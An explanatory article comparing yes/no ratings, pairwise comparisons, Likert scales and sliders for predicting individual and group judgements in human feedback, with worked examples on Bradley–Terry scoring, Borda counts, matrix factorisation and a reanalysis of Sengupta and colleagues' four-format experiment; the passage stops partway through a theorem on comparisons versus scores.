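# Which question format best predicts people's judgements: yes/no ratings, comparisons, Likert scales and sliders in human feedback

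## The four question formats and what it means to predict a judgement

Human feedback is a record of what people think about things they are shown, such as films, paintings, photographs of streets and, in recent years, the answers of AI systems. Survey researchers, streaming services and AI companies all collect it, but they can't ask every person about every item, so they ask a few questions and infer the remaining answers. The accuracy of these inferences depends partly on the form of the question. A person can say yes or no to one item, pick the better of two, give a mark out of five, or move a marker along a line.

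The four question formats differ in how much effort they take to answer and in the data they produce for analysis. They may also suit different purposes. One format might be best for predicting what a particular viewer will enjoy, and another for finding out which film an audience prefers.

### One question in four forms

Suppose a chatbot has explained to someone how to sleep better, and a developer wants to know how helpful the explanation was.

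The quickest format is a binary rating, in which the person sees one answer alone and says whether it was helpful, yes or no. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a familiar example. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgements, counts them among the most common ways of collecting feedback on systems already in use. A binary rating records whether an answer met the person's standard but not by how much it passed or fell short, so a barely helpful answer and the best explanation the person has ever read both get a yes.

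A pairwise comparison shows two answers and asks which is more helpful, sometimes with the option of a tie. Without that option it has only two possible results, so it is easy to confuse with a binary rating. *Simple Surveys* (Sengupta, Srebro and Evans, 2019), an experiment that tested all four formats on both individuals and groups, illustrates the difference: "Does this street appear safe?" is a binary rating, and "Which street appears safer?" is a comparison. Someone who finds both streets dangerous can still answer the second question. However, a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be wrong, so long as the alternative was worse. Comparing is often easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a rater may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1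 but still be sure which of two answers is more accurate.

In a Likert rating, a person scores one answer at a time on a short ordered scale, usually with five or seven points. One end might mean "incorrect or unhelpful" and the other "correct, clear, and notably helpful". The rating records roughly how good each answer is, but it doesn't show which of two answers the person prefers if both get a 4. AI developers sometimes also use "Likert" for a graded comparison of two answers, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This is a pairwise comparison that also measures the strength of the preference.

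A slider replaces the points of a Likert scale with a line. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants from 75 countries rate chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The scale is therefore not truly continuous, but a hundred steps is fine enough for most purposes. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders make the task more demanding, add noise to each person's own answers and make scores harder to compare between people.

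Statisticians call data ordinal when they show which item is better and cardinal when they also show by how much. A comparison is ordinal, and a slider score is meant to be cardinal. Likert ratings fall between the two, because their points have an order but averaging them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Slider scores of 80 and 60 can be converted into a comparison, but a comparison can't be converted back into scores. Binary ratings give only a rough order, since two answers that both receive a yes are tied.

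### Scale use and thresholds

A score depends on the person who gives it as well as on the item. Some people score high, some score low, and some avoid the ends of the scale. These habits, called scale use, can badly distort survey results. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, some parents rated the importance of thirteen qualities in a child on five-point scales. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, the survey's report on the experiment, found that the ratings of all thirteen qualities were positively correlated. Parents who rated obedience and good manners highly also tended to rate curiosity and independent judgement highly, although earlier research had treated the two pairs as opposites. The report suggests that this may be because people use different regions of the scale, so a generous rater gives every quality a higher score.

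Training reduces the problem, but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that even after careful training, the scale can vary substantially between participants, and from one day to another for the same participant. A common fix is to subtract each person's average score and divide by the spread of that person's scores. This assumes that everyone has seen a similar mix of items, since a person with a low average may be harsh or may have been given worse answers to rate.

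People also differ in their threshold for a binary rating, the level of quality at which they switch from "no" to "yes". A strict and a lenient person can agree exactly on how good an answer is and still give different ratings. Comparisons largely avoid these differences between raters. If someone scores everything ten points too high, the extra points cancel when that person compares two items.

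### One person's judgement and the group's

Three imaginary people have rated three chatbot answers on a slider.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 80 | 60 | A, B, C |
| Ben | 45 | 55 | 20 | B, A, C |
| Chloe | 55 | 30 | 70 | C, A, B |
| Group average | 63 | 55 | 50 | A, B, C |

The three people use the scale differently. Ana gives her least favourite answer 60, which is more than Ben gives his favourite. If all three switch to "yes" at 50, Ana approves of everything, Ben approves of B, and Chloe approves of A and C. Each answer then gets two approvals, so the approvals no longer rank the answers. If Ben's threshold drops to 40, A leads with three. With so few people, a single threshold can decide the result. In a large group with widely varying thresholds, the share of approvals can still rank the answers.

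Individual prediction means predicting a judgement that a particular person has not yet given. Suppose Chloe has not been asked to choose between A and C. She would pick C, but the group ranks C last, so using the group's order to predict her choice would give the wrong answer, A. A good prediction has to use her own earlier answers or those of people with similar tastes. Aggregate prediction means predicting how the group orders or chooses between items. Chloe's liking for C has little effect on the group's order, because two of the three people prefer A to C and two prefer B to C.

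A method can predict a group's overall judgement almost perfectly and still be mediocre at predicting each person's, because errors about individuals partly cancel when their judgements are pooled. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants to talk with four AI models and rank them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a language model, each person's profile and conversations and had it predict that person's ranking. Across all participants, the four models' strengths computed from the simulated rankings correlated at 0.99 with those computed from the human rankings, although the simulation swapped the top two models, which were close. GPT-4o identified an individual's favourite in only 40.1% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

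### Held-out tests

To find out how well a format predicts judgements, a researcher sets aside some of the collected judgements, fits a prediction method to the rest, and uses it to predict the ones set aside. Test error is the share of these held-out judgements that the method gets wrong. When each judgement is a choice between two items, random guessing gives an error of 50%, so a method with an error of 30% is useful and one with an error of 48% is close to worthless.

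The table shows how one prediction can have two quite different error rates. Suppose we predict that everyone shares the group's order, A before B before C. This prediction matches the majority's choice on all three pairs, so its aggregate test error is 0%. But three people judging three pairs make nine individual choices, and the prediction gets three of them wrong because Ben prefers B to A and Chloe prefers C to both A and B, so its individual test error is 33%.

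Held-out judgements must also come in some format. Comparisons are convenient because ratings on any scale can be used to predict which item people will choose, but they favour the pairwise format, since its training and test questions are then of the same kind.

Predictions of an individual's judgements can seldom reach zero error, because people disagree with themselves. In *PRISM-X*, each participant both scored the four models on a slider and ranked them after the same conversations. The two answers agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of trials, and Kirk and colleagues treat that figure as the ceiling for their simulation. The simulation's 40.1% is still poor, but it is 28.7 points below that ceiling, compared with 59.9 points below 100%.

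### From votes to scores

A pile of comparisons is not yet a ranking. The usual way to make one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item $i$ a score $r_i$ and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and A should win with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the scale has no natural zero. Two very good answers can therefore differ by the same amount as two very bad ones.

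The model estimates how much better one option is than another from votes that record only which option each person preferred. A 95 to 5 split between A and B implies a wider gap than a 73 to 27 split. The method relies on disagreement, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk caution that nobody can estimate the distance reliably when all observers give the same response.

It also relies on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures everything that matters about an answer, only differences between these numbers count, and votes are independent, with no effects of who is voting. According to the guide, these assumptions often fail in practice. Chloe's preference violates the last one. A model fitted to the pooled votes in the table has one score for A and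 one for C, places A higher, and treats her preference for C as chance. This may do little harm to an aggregate forecast, but it makes the model wrongly predict that Chloe prefers A.

The Borda score is simpler and needs no model of how people choose. It is an item's average rate of winning against all the others. With $n$ items, and with $p_{ij}$ as the proportion of votes in which $i$ beats $j$,

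$$\text{Borda}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

In the table, A beats B for two people out of three and beats C for two out of three, so its Borda score is (2/3 + 2/3)/2, or 0.67. B gets 0.50 and C gets 0.33, so the order is the same as for the averages. When the votes cover the pairs unevenly, an item compared only with weak items will score too high, because this simple score, unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, doesn't account for the strength of the opposition.

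### How AI developers use the answers

A reward model is a model that developers train on human feedback to score an AI system's responses. In the standard method, described by Lambert, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers alter a language model to output one number for each response. Training then pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the human's choice, which is 0.31 if the preferred response is ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. Developers next train the chatbot to produce responses that score well, so the reward model's scores replace human judgements on millions of responses that no person will read. Comparisons are also used to rank finished systems. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous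 models, and according to Arena's *FAQ* a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a leaderboard. LMArena, as the site called itself for a time, has written that these votes have changed how companies train models and which models they release. Both uses lack any information that the question format discards. A reward model trained on comparisons learns that one response should outscore another but not whether either is good, and one trained on thumbs-up buttons reflects the thresholds of the people who pressed them.

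### An old dispute

Psychologists argued about these formats long before chatbots existed. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to place items such as handwriting samples on a scale using only paired comparisons. He first stated the law for a single observer who compares each pair many times. To extend it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, he needed a further assumption about how opinions are distributed, which he thought safe only if prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. His model and the later Bradley-Terry model differ little in practice. Rensis Likert published his rating scale in 1932, and survey researchers have argued over ratings and rankings ever since.

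Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used the 1980 experiment on the qualities of children, in which some parents rated each quality and others picked the most and least desirable ones. The two methods put the qualities in nearly the same order for the sample as a whole, with a correlation of 0.966 according to the survey's own report. They gave different results for how individual parents differed. In the rankings, independence and obedience were opposite ends of one dimension, and parents' social background, religion and race accounted for 44% of the variation along it. The corresponding figure for ratings was 27%. The report favoured rankings, but Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings were more valid. AI developers have also cited the 1985 comparison, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024),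 a paper on combining ratings with preferences.

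## An experiment that tested all four formats on both targets

In a paper posted in December 2018, Sengupta and colleagues tested how well each of the four formats predicts an individual's choices and a group's, whereas the survey experiments of the 1980s had compared one kind of rating with one kind of ranking. The best format differed between individuals and groups. For individuals, sliders did best, pairwise comparisons did reasonably well, and binary ratings did worst. For groups, binary ratings were among the best and pairwise comparisons were the worst.

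The poor result for comparisons is surprising because people who want a collective ranking of ideas, photographs or chatbots usually ask for comparisons. This result also has the weakest support, mostly because of how the researchers turned votes into a group ranking.

### The design

Sengupta and colleagues put together three sets of 100 items. People judged how safe streets looked in Google Street View images, how much they liked paintings, and how funny animal GIFs were. The researchers recruited 46 to 50 paid online crowd workers for each of the twelve combinations of set and format, for a total of between 552 and 600 completed surveys.

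Every worker answered 80 questions in one format and made 20 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the 80 answers to fit a prediction method, then tested it on the 20 held-out comparisons by predicting which item the worker had picked in each. Workers in the pairwise groups therefore made 100 comparisons in total, while those in the slider groups answered 80 slider questions and made 20 comparisons.

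Even a survey this long leaves gaps, because 80 ratings can't cover 100 items, and 80 comparisons cover less than 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. To fill the gaps, the researchers used a technique from film recommendation systems.

### How matrix factorisation fills the gaps

Matrix factorisation starts with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each item and answers in some of the cells. It predicts the empty cells on the assumption that a few hidden traits explain most of the answers. Each person $i$ gets a short list of numbers, $u_i$, and each item $j$ gets a list of the same length, $v_j$. To predict how person $i$ would rate item $j$, the method multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, written $u_i^{\top}v_j$.

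No one tells the method what the traits are. It looks for the numbers that best reproduce the known answers. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, use the method to shorten questionnaires, and their loss function is essentially the one in the four-format experiment. With an equal penalty on people and items, it is

$$\min_{U,V}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\left(R_{ij}-u_i^{\top}v_j\right)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2\right)$$

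Here $R_{ij}$ is the answer that person $i$ gave about item $j$, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if that answer exists and 0 otherwise, so missing answers add nothing to the total. The first part of the formula penalises predictions that differ from the known answers. The second part penalises large numbers, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Without this second penalty, the method could fit the quirks of a small set of answers and then predict new ones badly.

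Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate four GIFs, and we write each score as points above or below neutral.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +20 | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| Ben | +10 | +5 | −10 | ? |
| Chloe | −20 | −10 | +20 | ? |

One trait is enough for this example. The calculation starts with guesses of 10, 5, −10 and −5 for the four GIFs. While these stay fixed, the best number for a person is the sum of their scores, each multiplied by that GIF's number, divided by $\lambda$ plus the sum of those GIFs' squared numbers. With $\lambda$ at zero, Chloe gets (−200 − 50 − 200)/(100 + 25 + 100), which is −2. The same formula gives Ana 2 and Ben 1. The next step holds the people's numbers fixed and recalculates the GIFs' numbers in the same way. A computer alternates between the two steps until the numbers settle, which they already have in this example.

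Multiplying each person's number by each GIF's number fills in the empty cells. Ben's prediction for Dog 2 is 1 × −5 = −5, and Chloe's is −2 × −5 = +10. Only Ana has rated Dog 2, and she disliked it, but Chloe's tastes are opposite to Ana's, so the method predicts that Chloe will like it. It also predicts that Chloe would pick Dog 2 over Cat 2 and Dog 1 over Dog 2. If $\lambda$ is 25 and the GIFs' numbers stay the same, Chloe's number shrinks to −1.8 and her prediction for Dog 2 shrinks to +9, a more cautious guess.

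The numbers also work as coordinates, so a researcher can draw a map of people and items. Sengupta and colleagues used such maps to show that respondents had understood the same question differently, which an average score doesn't show.

The first part of the loss squares the distance between answer and prediction, which makes more sense for slider scores than for yes/no ratings, which can only be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions of missing survey answers can improve when the model treats answers as ordered categories instead of plain numbers. A model built for yes/no data might therefore have narrowed the gap between yes/no ratings and sliders.

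Comparisons are harder to fit into the table because each one involves two items and so has no single cell. One solution is to give each pair its own column, but then each person fills only 80 of 4,950 columns, which leaves the method very little data. A better solution is to keep a set of numbers for each item and fit the difference between two items' predicted scores to the person's choice. Sengupta and colleagues don't explain which they used, but comparisons did fairly well on individuals, which would be hard to achieve with a separate column for every pair.

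### What the experiment found

The general pattern held across streets, paintings and GIFs.

| Format | Predicting one person | Predicting the group | Time per answer | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Best | Best, level with binary | About 50% longer than the others | 6.6 bits |
| Likert | Middle, similar to pairwise | In between | Shorter | 2.3 bits |
| Pairwise | Middle, similar to Likert | Worst | Shorter | 1 bit |
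| Binary | Worst | Best, level with slider | Shorter | 1 bit |

For the GIFs, test error (the share of wrong choices) ranged from 15% or less to 32% or more.

In their abstract, Sengupta and colleagues name binary ratings as the best format for predicting groups' judgements, but in their detailed results, binary ratings and sliders perform about equally well. This hardly changes the practical advice, since a yes or no takes less time and effort than a slider. The slider's extra detail brought little or no benefit once the researchers had pooled the answers, but this doesn't show that a group's verdict becomes clearer when people give less detail. The extra detail did help with personal recommendations, and the researchers point out that Netflix was using binary ratings for that purpose.

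The last column of the table gives the theoretical maximum in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A five-point scale can carry at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. The paper gives 2.5, a small mistake that affects none of the test errors. A slider with 100 positions can carry log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, but only if people use all the positions equally often and place the marker with perfect consistency. If someone's score for the same GIF varies by ten points from one day to the next, most of the extra positions record that variation.

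About 48 workers made 20 held-out comparisons each, so each error rate is based on fewer than a thousand choices. At an error rate of around 30%, the difference between two formats has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points from chance alone. The true margin is somewhat wider because one person's 20 choices are not independent. A gap of two or three points in a single set is therefore weak evidence that one format is better, and the agreement between the three sets is more persuasive than the result from any one of them.

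The sets also differ in how far they depend on personal taste. Most people can agree that a boarded-up street looks unsafe, but there is less reason to expect agreement about a painting. *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception* (Gu, Quintana and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement about street images among 309 university students, using two formats and six qualities such as safety and beauty. It reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Different students' comparisons had an average kappa of 0.589. When the same students answered again ten days later, the median kappa between their first and second answers was 0.638 or 0.706, depending on how heavily the statistic penalised large changes. So the students agreed with one another almost as well as with their own earlier answers, and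 for judgements like these the group's ranking is a decent guide to each member's choices.

Agreement varies even among questions about streets. In Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013), *The Collaborative Image of The City*, thousands of website visitors compared photographs of New York, Boston and two Austrian cities. Scores for how safe a place looked were highly reproducible, much more so than scores for how unique it looked, although visitors had also cast fewer votes on uniqueness. A format's rank on one set of items may not hold for a question on which people agree more or less.

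### How strong the individual results are

The held-out questions were all comparisons, which should have helped the pairwise format. The slider won anyway, which makes its lead more convincing.

Simple arithmetic, which Sengupta and colleagues don't give, explains the weakness of binary ratings. Suppose a worker says yes to 50 of the 100 items. Two items drawn at random then get different answers only about half the time. The other pairs are ties, and guessing on them produces an overall error of about 25%, even if the worker is perfectly consistent. If the worker uses all five points on a Likert scale equally, only 19% of pairs are tied, and the error is about 10%. Ties on a slider are rare. Matrix factorisation can break some ties using the answers of people with similar tastes, but binary ratings leave many more ties to break.

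A slider answer takes about 50% longer, so 48 slider questions take as long as 72 in the other formats. If no one rates the same item twice, 72 ratings cover both items in 52% of all possible pairs, while 48 ratings cover both in 23%. For the remaining pairs, the method has to predict at least one of the two scores from other people's answers. The slider's lead after 80 questions therefore overstates its lead in a fixed amount of time. It may still be ahead, since each answer is much more detailed, but for an organisation that pays by the hour, the relevant comparison is between the slider's error after 48 questions and the other formats' error after 72.

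The order of the other formats by speed can also change. Gu and colleagues found that people took longer to compare two street images than to rate one on a five-point scale, probably because they had two images to look at. Comparing two GIFs should be slower still, since people have to watch both.

Also, no one in the experiment answered the same question twice, so the lowest possible error is unknown. The ten-day repeat by Gu and colleagues gives a rough idea. Counting only exact matches, the median kappa for comparisons was 0.581. For a question with two equally common answers, this would mean that people changed their answer 21% of the time. If both sets of answers were equally noisy, about 12% of the answers on each occasion went against the person's settled preference. A method that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would still get those 12% wrong.

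These figures are approximate, because the students could also answer that two images were equal, and because ten days is longer than the time between two questions in one survey. But if the floor is 12%, an individual error of 30% would be slightly more than halfway from guessing to the best possible prediction.

The same repeat shows how counting only exact matches can make scales look unreliable. By that measure, five-point ratings were less consistent than comparisons, with a median kappa of 0.516. When the researchers gave partial credit for small changes and penalised large ones heavily, the five-point figure rose to 0.856, above the 0.706 for comparisons. People often changed their rating by a point but seldom moved from one end of the scale to the other. A one-point change affects predictions of which of two items someone will choose only if the person's ratings of the two were close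 to begin with.

The slider's advantage over comparisons may also depend on having 100 items. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 crowd workers to judge ten paintings with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 possible pairs. Software then built a ranking from each worker's answers in each format and showed the worker all three rankings without labels. Excluding ties, 243 workers thought the ranking from their comparisons best matched their taste, 107 chose the one from stars, and 98 the one from free numbers. Workers tended to favour the format they had used most recently, but the ranking from comparisons was the most popular whichever format came last.

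The two results can both hold, even though free numbers are the closest format here to a slider, because these workers compared every pair, while those in Sengupta and colleagues' study compared fewer than one in sixty. The comparison ranking also drew on 45 answers, and the others on ten each. Stars had a further disadvantage, because five levels can't rank ten paintings without ties. Many workers found free numbers confusing because they had to remember all their earlier scores to keep the scale consistent. A slider with fixed ends reduces that problem. When there are only a few items, people can compare them thoroughly, and the resulting order is very good, but a full comparison of 100 items would take each person 4,950 questions.

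### Why comparisons did badly for groups

A group's ranking is made up of its members' choices, so answers that predict individuals well should also predict the group well. This held for sliders, but comparisons predicted individuals about as well as Likert ratings did and predicted groups worst of the four formats. The comparison votes may have lacked the information needed to predict the group's ranking, or the scoring may have lost it. The calculations that follow don't appear in the paper.

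Forty-six workers who answer 80 questions each make 3,680 comparisons. If the software draws pairs at random, some pairs repeat, and the comparisons cover about 52% of the 4,950 possible pairs. If each worker answers only eight questions, the comparisons cover about 7%. Ratings leave no such gaps, since 3,680 ratings provide about 37 for every item.

A good ranking doesn't need a vote on every pair. In an example from *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026), A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, so A is probably better than D, although no one has compared them. A Bradley–Terry model makes such inferences automatically, as does the algorithm in *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012). In that algorithm, a walker moves from item to item, usually towards whichever one won, and each item's score is how often the walker visits it, so beating a strong opponent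 counts for more than beating a weak one.

Negahban and colleagues also show that any method needs on the order of $n \log n$ random comparisons to rank $n$ items consistently, because with fewer, some items may have no chain of comparisons linking them to the rest. For 100 items, $n \log n$ is about 460, though this is only a rough guide because "on the order of" may leave out a constant factor. Eight questions each would give 368 comparisons, and 80 each would give 3,680, about eight times the guide figure. Missing pairs could therefore explain a poor group ranking after a few questions, but they are a less likely explanation after 80.

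Studies of real votes support this. Salesses and colleagues found that with 22 to 32 votes per image, two separate sets of votes produced similar scores, with a squared correlation above 75%. For a slightly stricter standard, Gu and colleagues recommend at least 22 comparisons or 12 five-point ratings per image. Each comparison involves two images, so both options require roughly the same number of answers. In the four-format experiment, each item appeared in about 74 training comparisons, or in about 37 ratings in the other groups, well above the recommended minimums.

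Sengupta and colleagues turned comparisons into a group order with a Borda score, which for 100 items means dividing each item's total by 99. This is correct when every item has been compared with all 99 others. With random pairs, an item would have been compared with only about 52 others on average, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted the other 47. If they treated a missing pair as a zero, each missing comparison lowered the item's score.

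Suppose one GIF was compared with 45 others and won 27 times, while another was compared with 59 and won 31 times. Their win rates are 60% and 53%. Dividing each GIF's wins by 99 instead gives scores of 0.27 and 0.31, which puts the GIF with the lower win rate ahead because it appeared more often. Such differences in appearances are common with random pairs, since about a third of the items would be compared with fewer than 47 others or more than 57.

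The harm from counting missing pairs as zero depends on which pairs happen to be missing. When all pairs are equally likely to be missing, the zeros add noise but don't consistently favour any item, and with enough data they are harmless. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest version of the rule, in which an item's score is its number of wins and missing pairs add nothing. They prove that it recovers the top items as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, without the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model.

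The constant factor is large, though. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between the last item that belongs in the top group and the first that doesn't, measured as the difference in their chances of beating a random item. If each pair has an average of $c$ comparisons, Shah and Wainwright guarantee success when

$$\Delta \geq 8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{nc}}$$

and show that no method can be reliable in every case if the 8 becomes 1/7. With 100 items and 3,680 comparisons, $c$ is about 0.74. The guarantee then requires a gap of about 2, which is impossible, because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The theorem is reassuring about very large surveys and says nothing useful about one of this size.

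An average item wins half of its contests. Its number of wins varies both because it wins some close contests by luck and because it happens to appear more or less often. Dividing wins by appearances removes the second source of variation. For an average item, this halves the variance of the score, which is as good as doubling the number of comparisons, and the improvement is larger for stronger items. If the researchers did count missing pairs as zeros, and the software didn't balance how often each item appeared, the pairwise format could therefore have lost the equivalent of half its data or more.

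The test data were also sparse. Forty-six workers each made 20 held-out comparisons, giving 920 votes that covered about 17% of the pairs, and more than nine in ten of the covered pairs had a single vote. The paper doesn't make clear whether the group test used only these votes or pooled the held-out votes of all four format groups. Even with pooling, most pairs would have had one vote or none. When a pair has only one vote, the "group's choice" is one person's choice. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a method that correctly predicts A will still be marked wrong three times in ten when tested against a single vote. This noise affects every format, so it can't by itself explain why comparisons came last, but it makes differences between formats harder to detect and makes good predictions look worse than they are.

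Salesses and colleagues had met the problem of uneven pairs and dealt with it in the score. They divide an image's wins by its own appearances to get a win ratio $W$, do the same with its losses to get a loss ratio $L$, and then correct for the opposition:

$$Q_i=\frac{10}{3}\left(W_i+\overline{W}_{\text{beaten by } i}-\overline{L}_{\text{beat } i}+1\right)$$

The second term is the average win ratio of the images that $i$ beat, so beating a strong image raises the score more. The third is the average loss ratio of the images that beat $i$, so losing to a weak image lowers the score more. The remaining numbers rescale the score to run from 0 to 10. The researchers had 93,622 votes on safety and estimate that two independent sets of that size would give scores with a squared correlation of 86%. Sengupta and colleagues question this kind of use, yet the group scores were stable.

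A format could give the same wrong order every time, so stability doesn't show that it is accurate. But Gu and colleagues used both comparisons and five-point ratings on the same street images, and the group scores from the two formats mostly had correlations above 0.7, many of them above 0.8. If two formats produce nearly the same order, one can't be far better than the other at predicting what the group prefers. Neither study included sliders or binary ratings or tested predictions on held-out choices, so they don't overturn the original result. They suggest that comparisons can rank items for a group when the scoring accounts for which items were compared with each other.

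Random pairing may also have wasted some votes because, as Goldberger and Rudi point out, a vote between the two worst items reveals little about which are best. They propose using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to quickly separate good items from bad, then comparing the leading candidates. In their simulations, this picked the best few items better than existing methods did, but they haven't tried it with human judges. The method is better suited to finding a winner than to producing the full ranking that the four-format experiment tested.

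Reanalysing the original votes could settle much of this. If the pairwise format performed as well as the others when scored with a Bradley–Terry model, or simply by wins divided by appearances, the original scoring would be at fault. If comparisons still came last, the format itself would be the more likely cause. No one appears to have published such a reanalysis, or a replication with all four formats and both targets. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the experiment as concurrent work, tested which questions to ask each person, not which format to use.

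## When a comparison tells more than a score

Because anyone can convert slider scores into comparisons, but not the reverse, scores seem bound to contain at least as much information, and the poor group results for comparisons in the four-format experiment look like what one should expect. Information theory has a theorem behind this argument, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is some data about an unknown $X$, and $Z$ is anything computed from $Y$ alone, then

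$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity provides about another. Sorting, rounding or averaging the data can lose information about $X$ but can't add any.

The theorem covers only comparisons computed from scores. Someone who is asked which of two streets looks safer compares the streets themselves. The choice and the scores start from the same impressions, but turning an impression into a number can add errors, for instance when a person no longer remembers what a 70 meant ten items ago. If those errors are large enough, the direct choice is better evidence.

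### Seven tasks asked both ways

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this happens in practice. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned each worker to a scoring or comparing version. In one task, some workers estimated the distance between two cities in miles, while others picked which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

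Five of the tasks had correct answers, and in those a tie between two scores counted as half an error. The other two, rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search for "Internet", had no correct answers, so "error" there means the share of answers on which workers disagreed. A year later, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) published revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Each cell below gives the figure for comparing first, then the one for scoring.

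| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, revised | Median time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
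| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks in the original table and in six of seven in the revised one. The most striking result, for city distances, nearly disappeared in the revision. The original table may have had a figure in the wrong place, since the 144 seconds it lists for comparing spelling is the revised table's time for scoring distances.

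The advantage of comparisons is clearest for circles and piano notes, which workers could see or hear. It is smallest for the taglines, which are the closest of the seven to a question about taste. For taglines, comparisons did better than scores in one table and worse in the other, and the 44% disagreement rate is close to the 50% expected from coin flips. So the experiment is good evidence that people perceive differences better than they estimate quantities, but weaker evidence about preferences.

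The scoring and the timing both favoured comparisons. Workers who guessed the same age for two people got half an error on that pair, whereas workers in the comparing group could not give a tie. The times are for a whole task, and the comparing version showed the items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, that version asked for half as many answers, and the time per answer was about the same in both formats.

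Still, the results contradict the idea that people compare two items by scoring each in their head and reporting the higher one. If they did, direct comparisons and converted scores would contain the same errors. The results don't show that a single comparison is less noisy than a single score, though. Let $\sigma_c$ be the typical error in a score and $\sigma_o$ the typical error in a person's sense of the difference between two items. Subtracting one score from another combines two errors, so the difference has a typical error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, about 1.41 times that of one score. Direct comparisons only need $\sigma_o$ to be below $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$ to beat converted scores. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues assumed that $\sigma_o$ would usually be below $\sigma_c$ itself, but they replaced this with the weaker claim in the 2016 journal version.

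### From one answer to many

A comparison can be more accurate than a pair of scores and still be the worse purchase, since it provides one bit at most. Shah and colleagues asked which format gives better estimates after pooling many answers. Their Theorem 1 imagines $n$ items, each with a true quality no more than $B$ away from the average, and a total of $N$ answers spread evenly over the items or pairs. It concerns the average squared error per item, $R$, for the best possible method in the worst possible case. For a large enough $N$,

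$$R_{\text{scores}}=\sigma_c^2\,\frac{n}{N}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{n}{N}\;\leq\; R_{\text{comparisons}}\;\leq\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{n}{N}$$

The formula for scores is the familiar one for an average. With 100 items and 3,700 scores, each item has 37 scores, and the squared error is $\sigma_c^2/37$. For comparisons the theorem gives only a lower and an upper limit, which depend on

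$$\kappa=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

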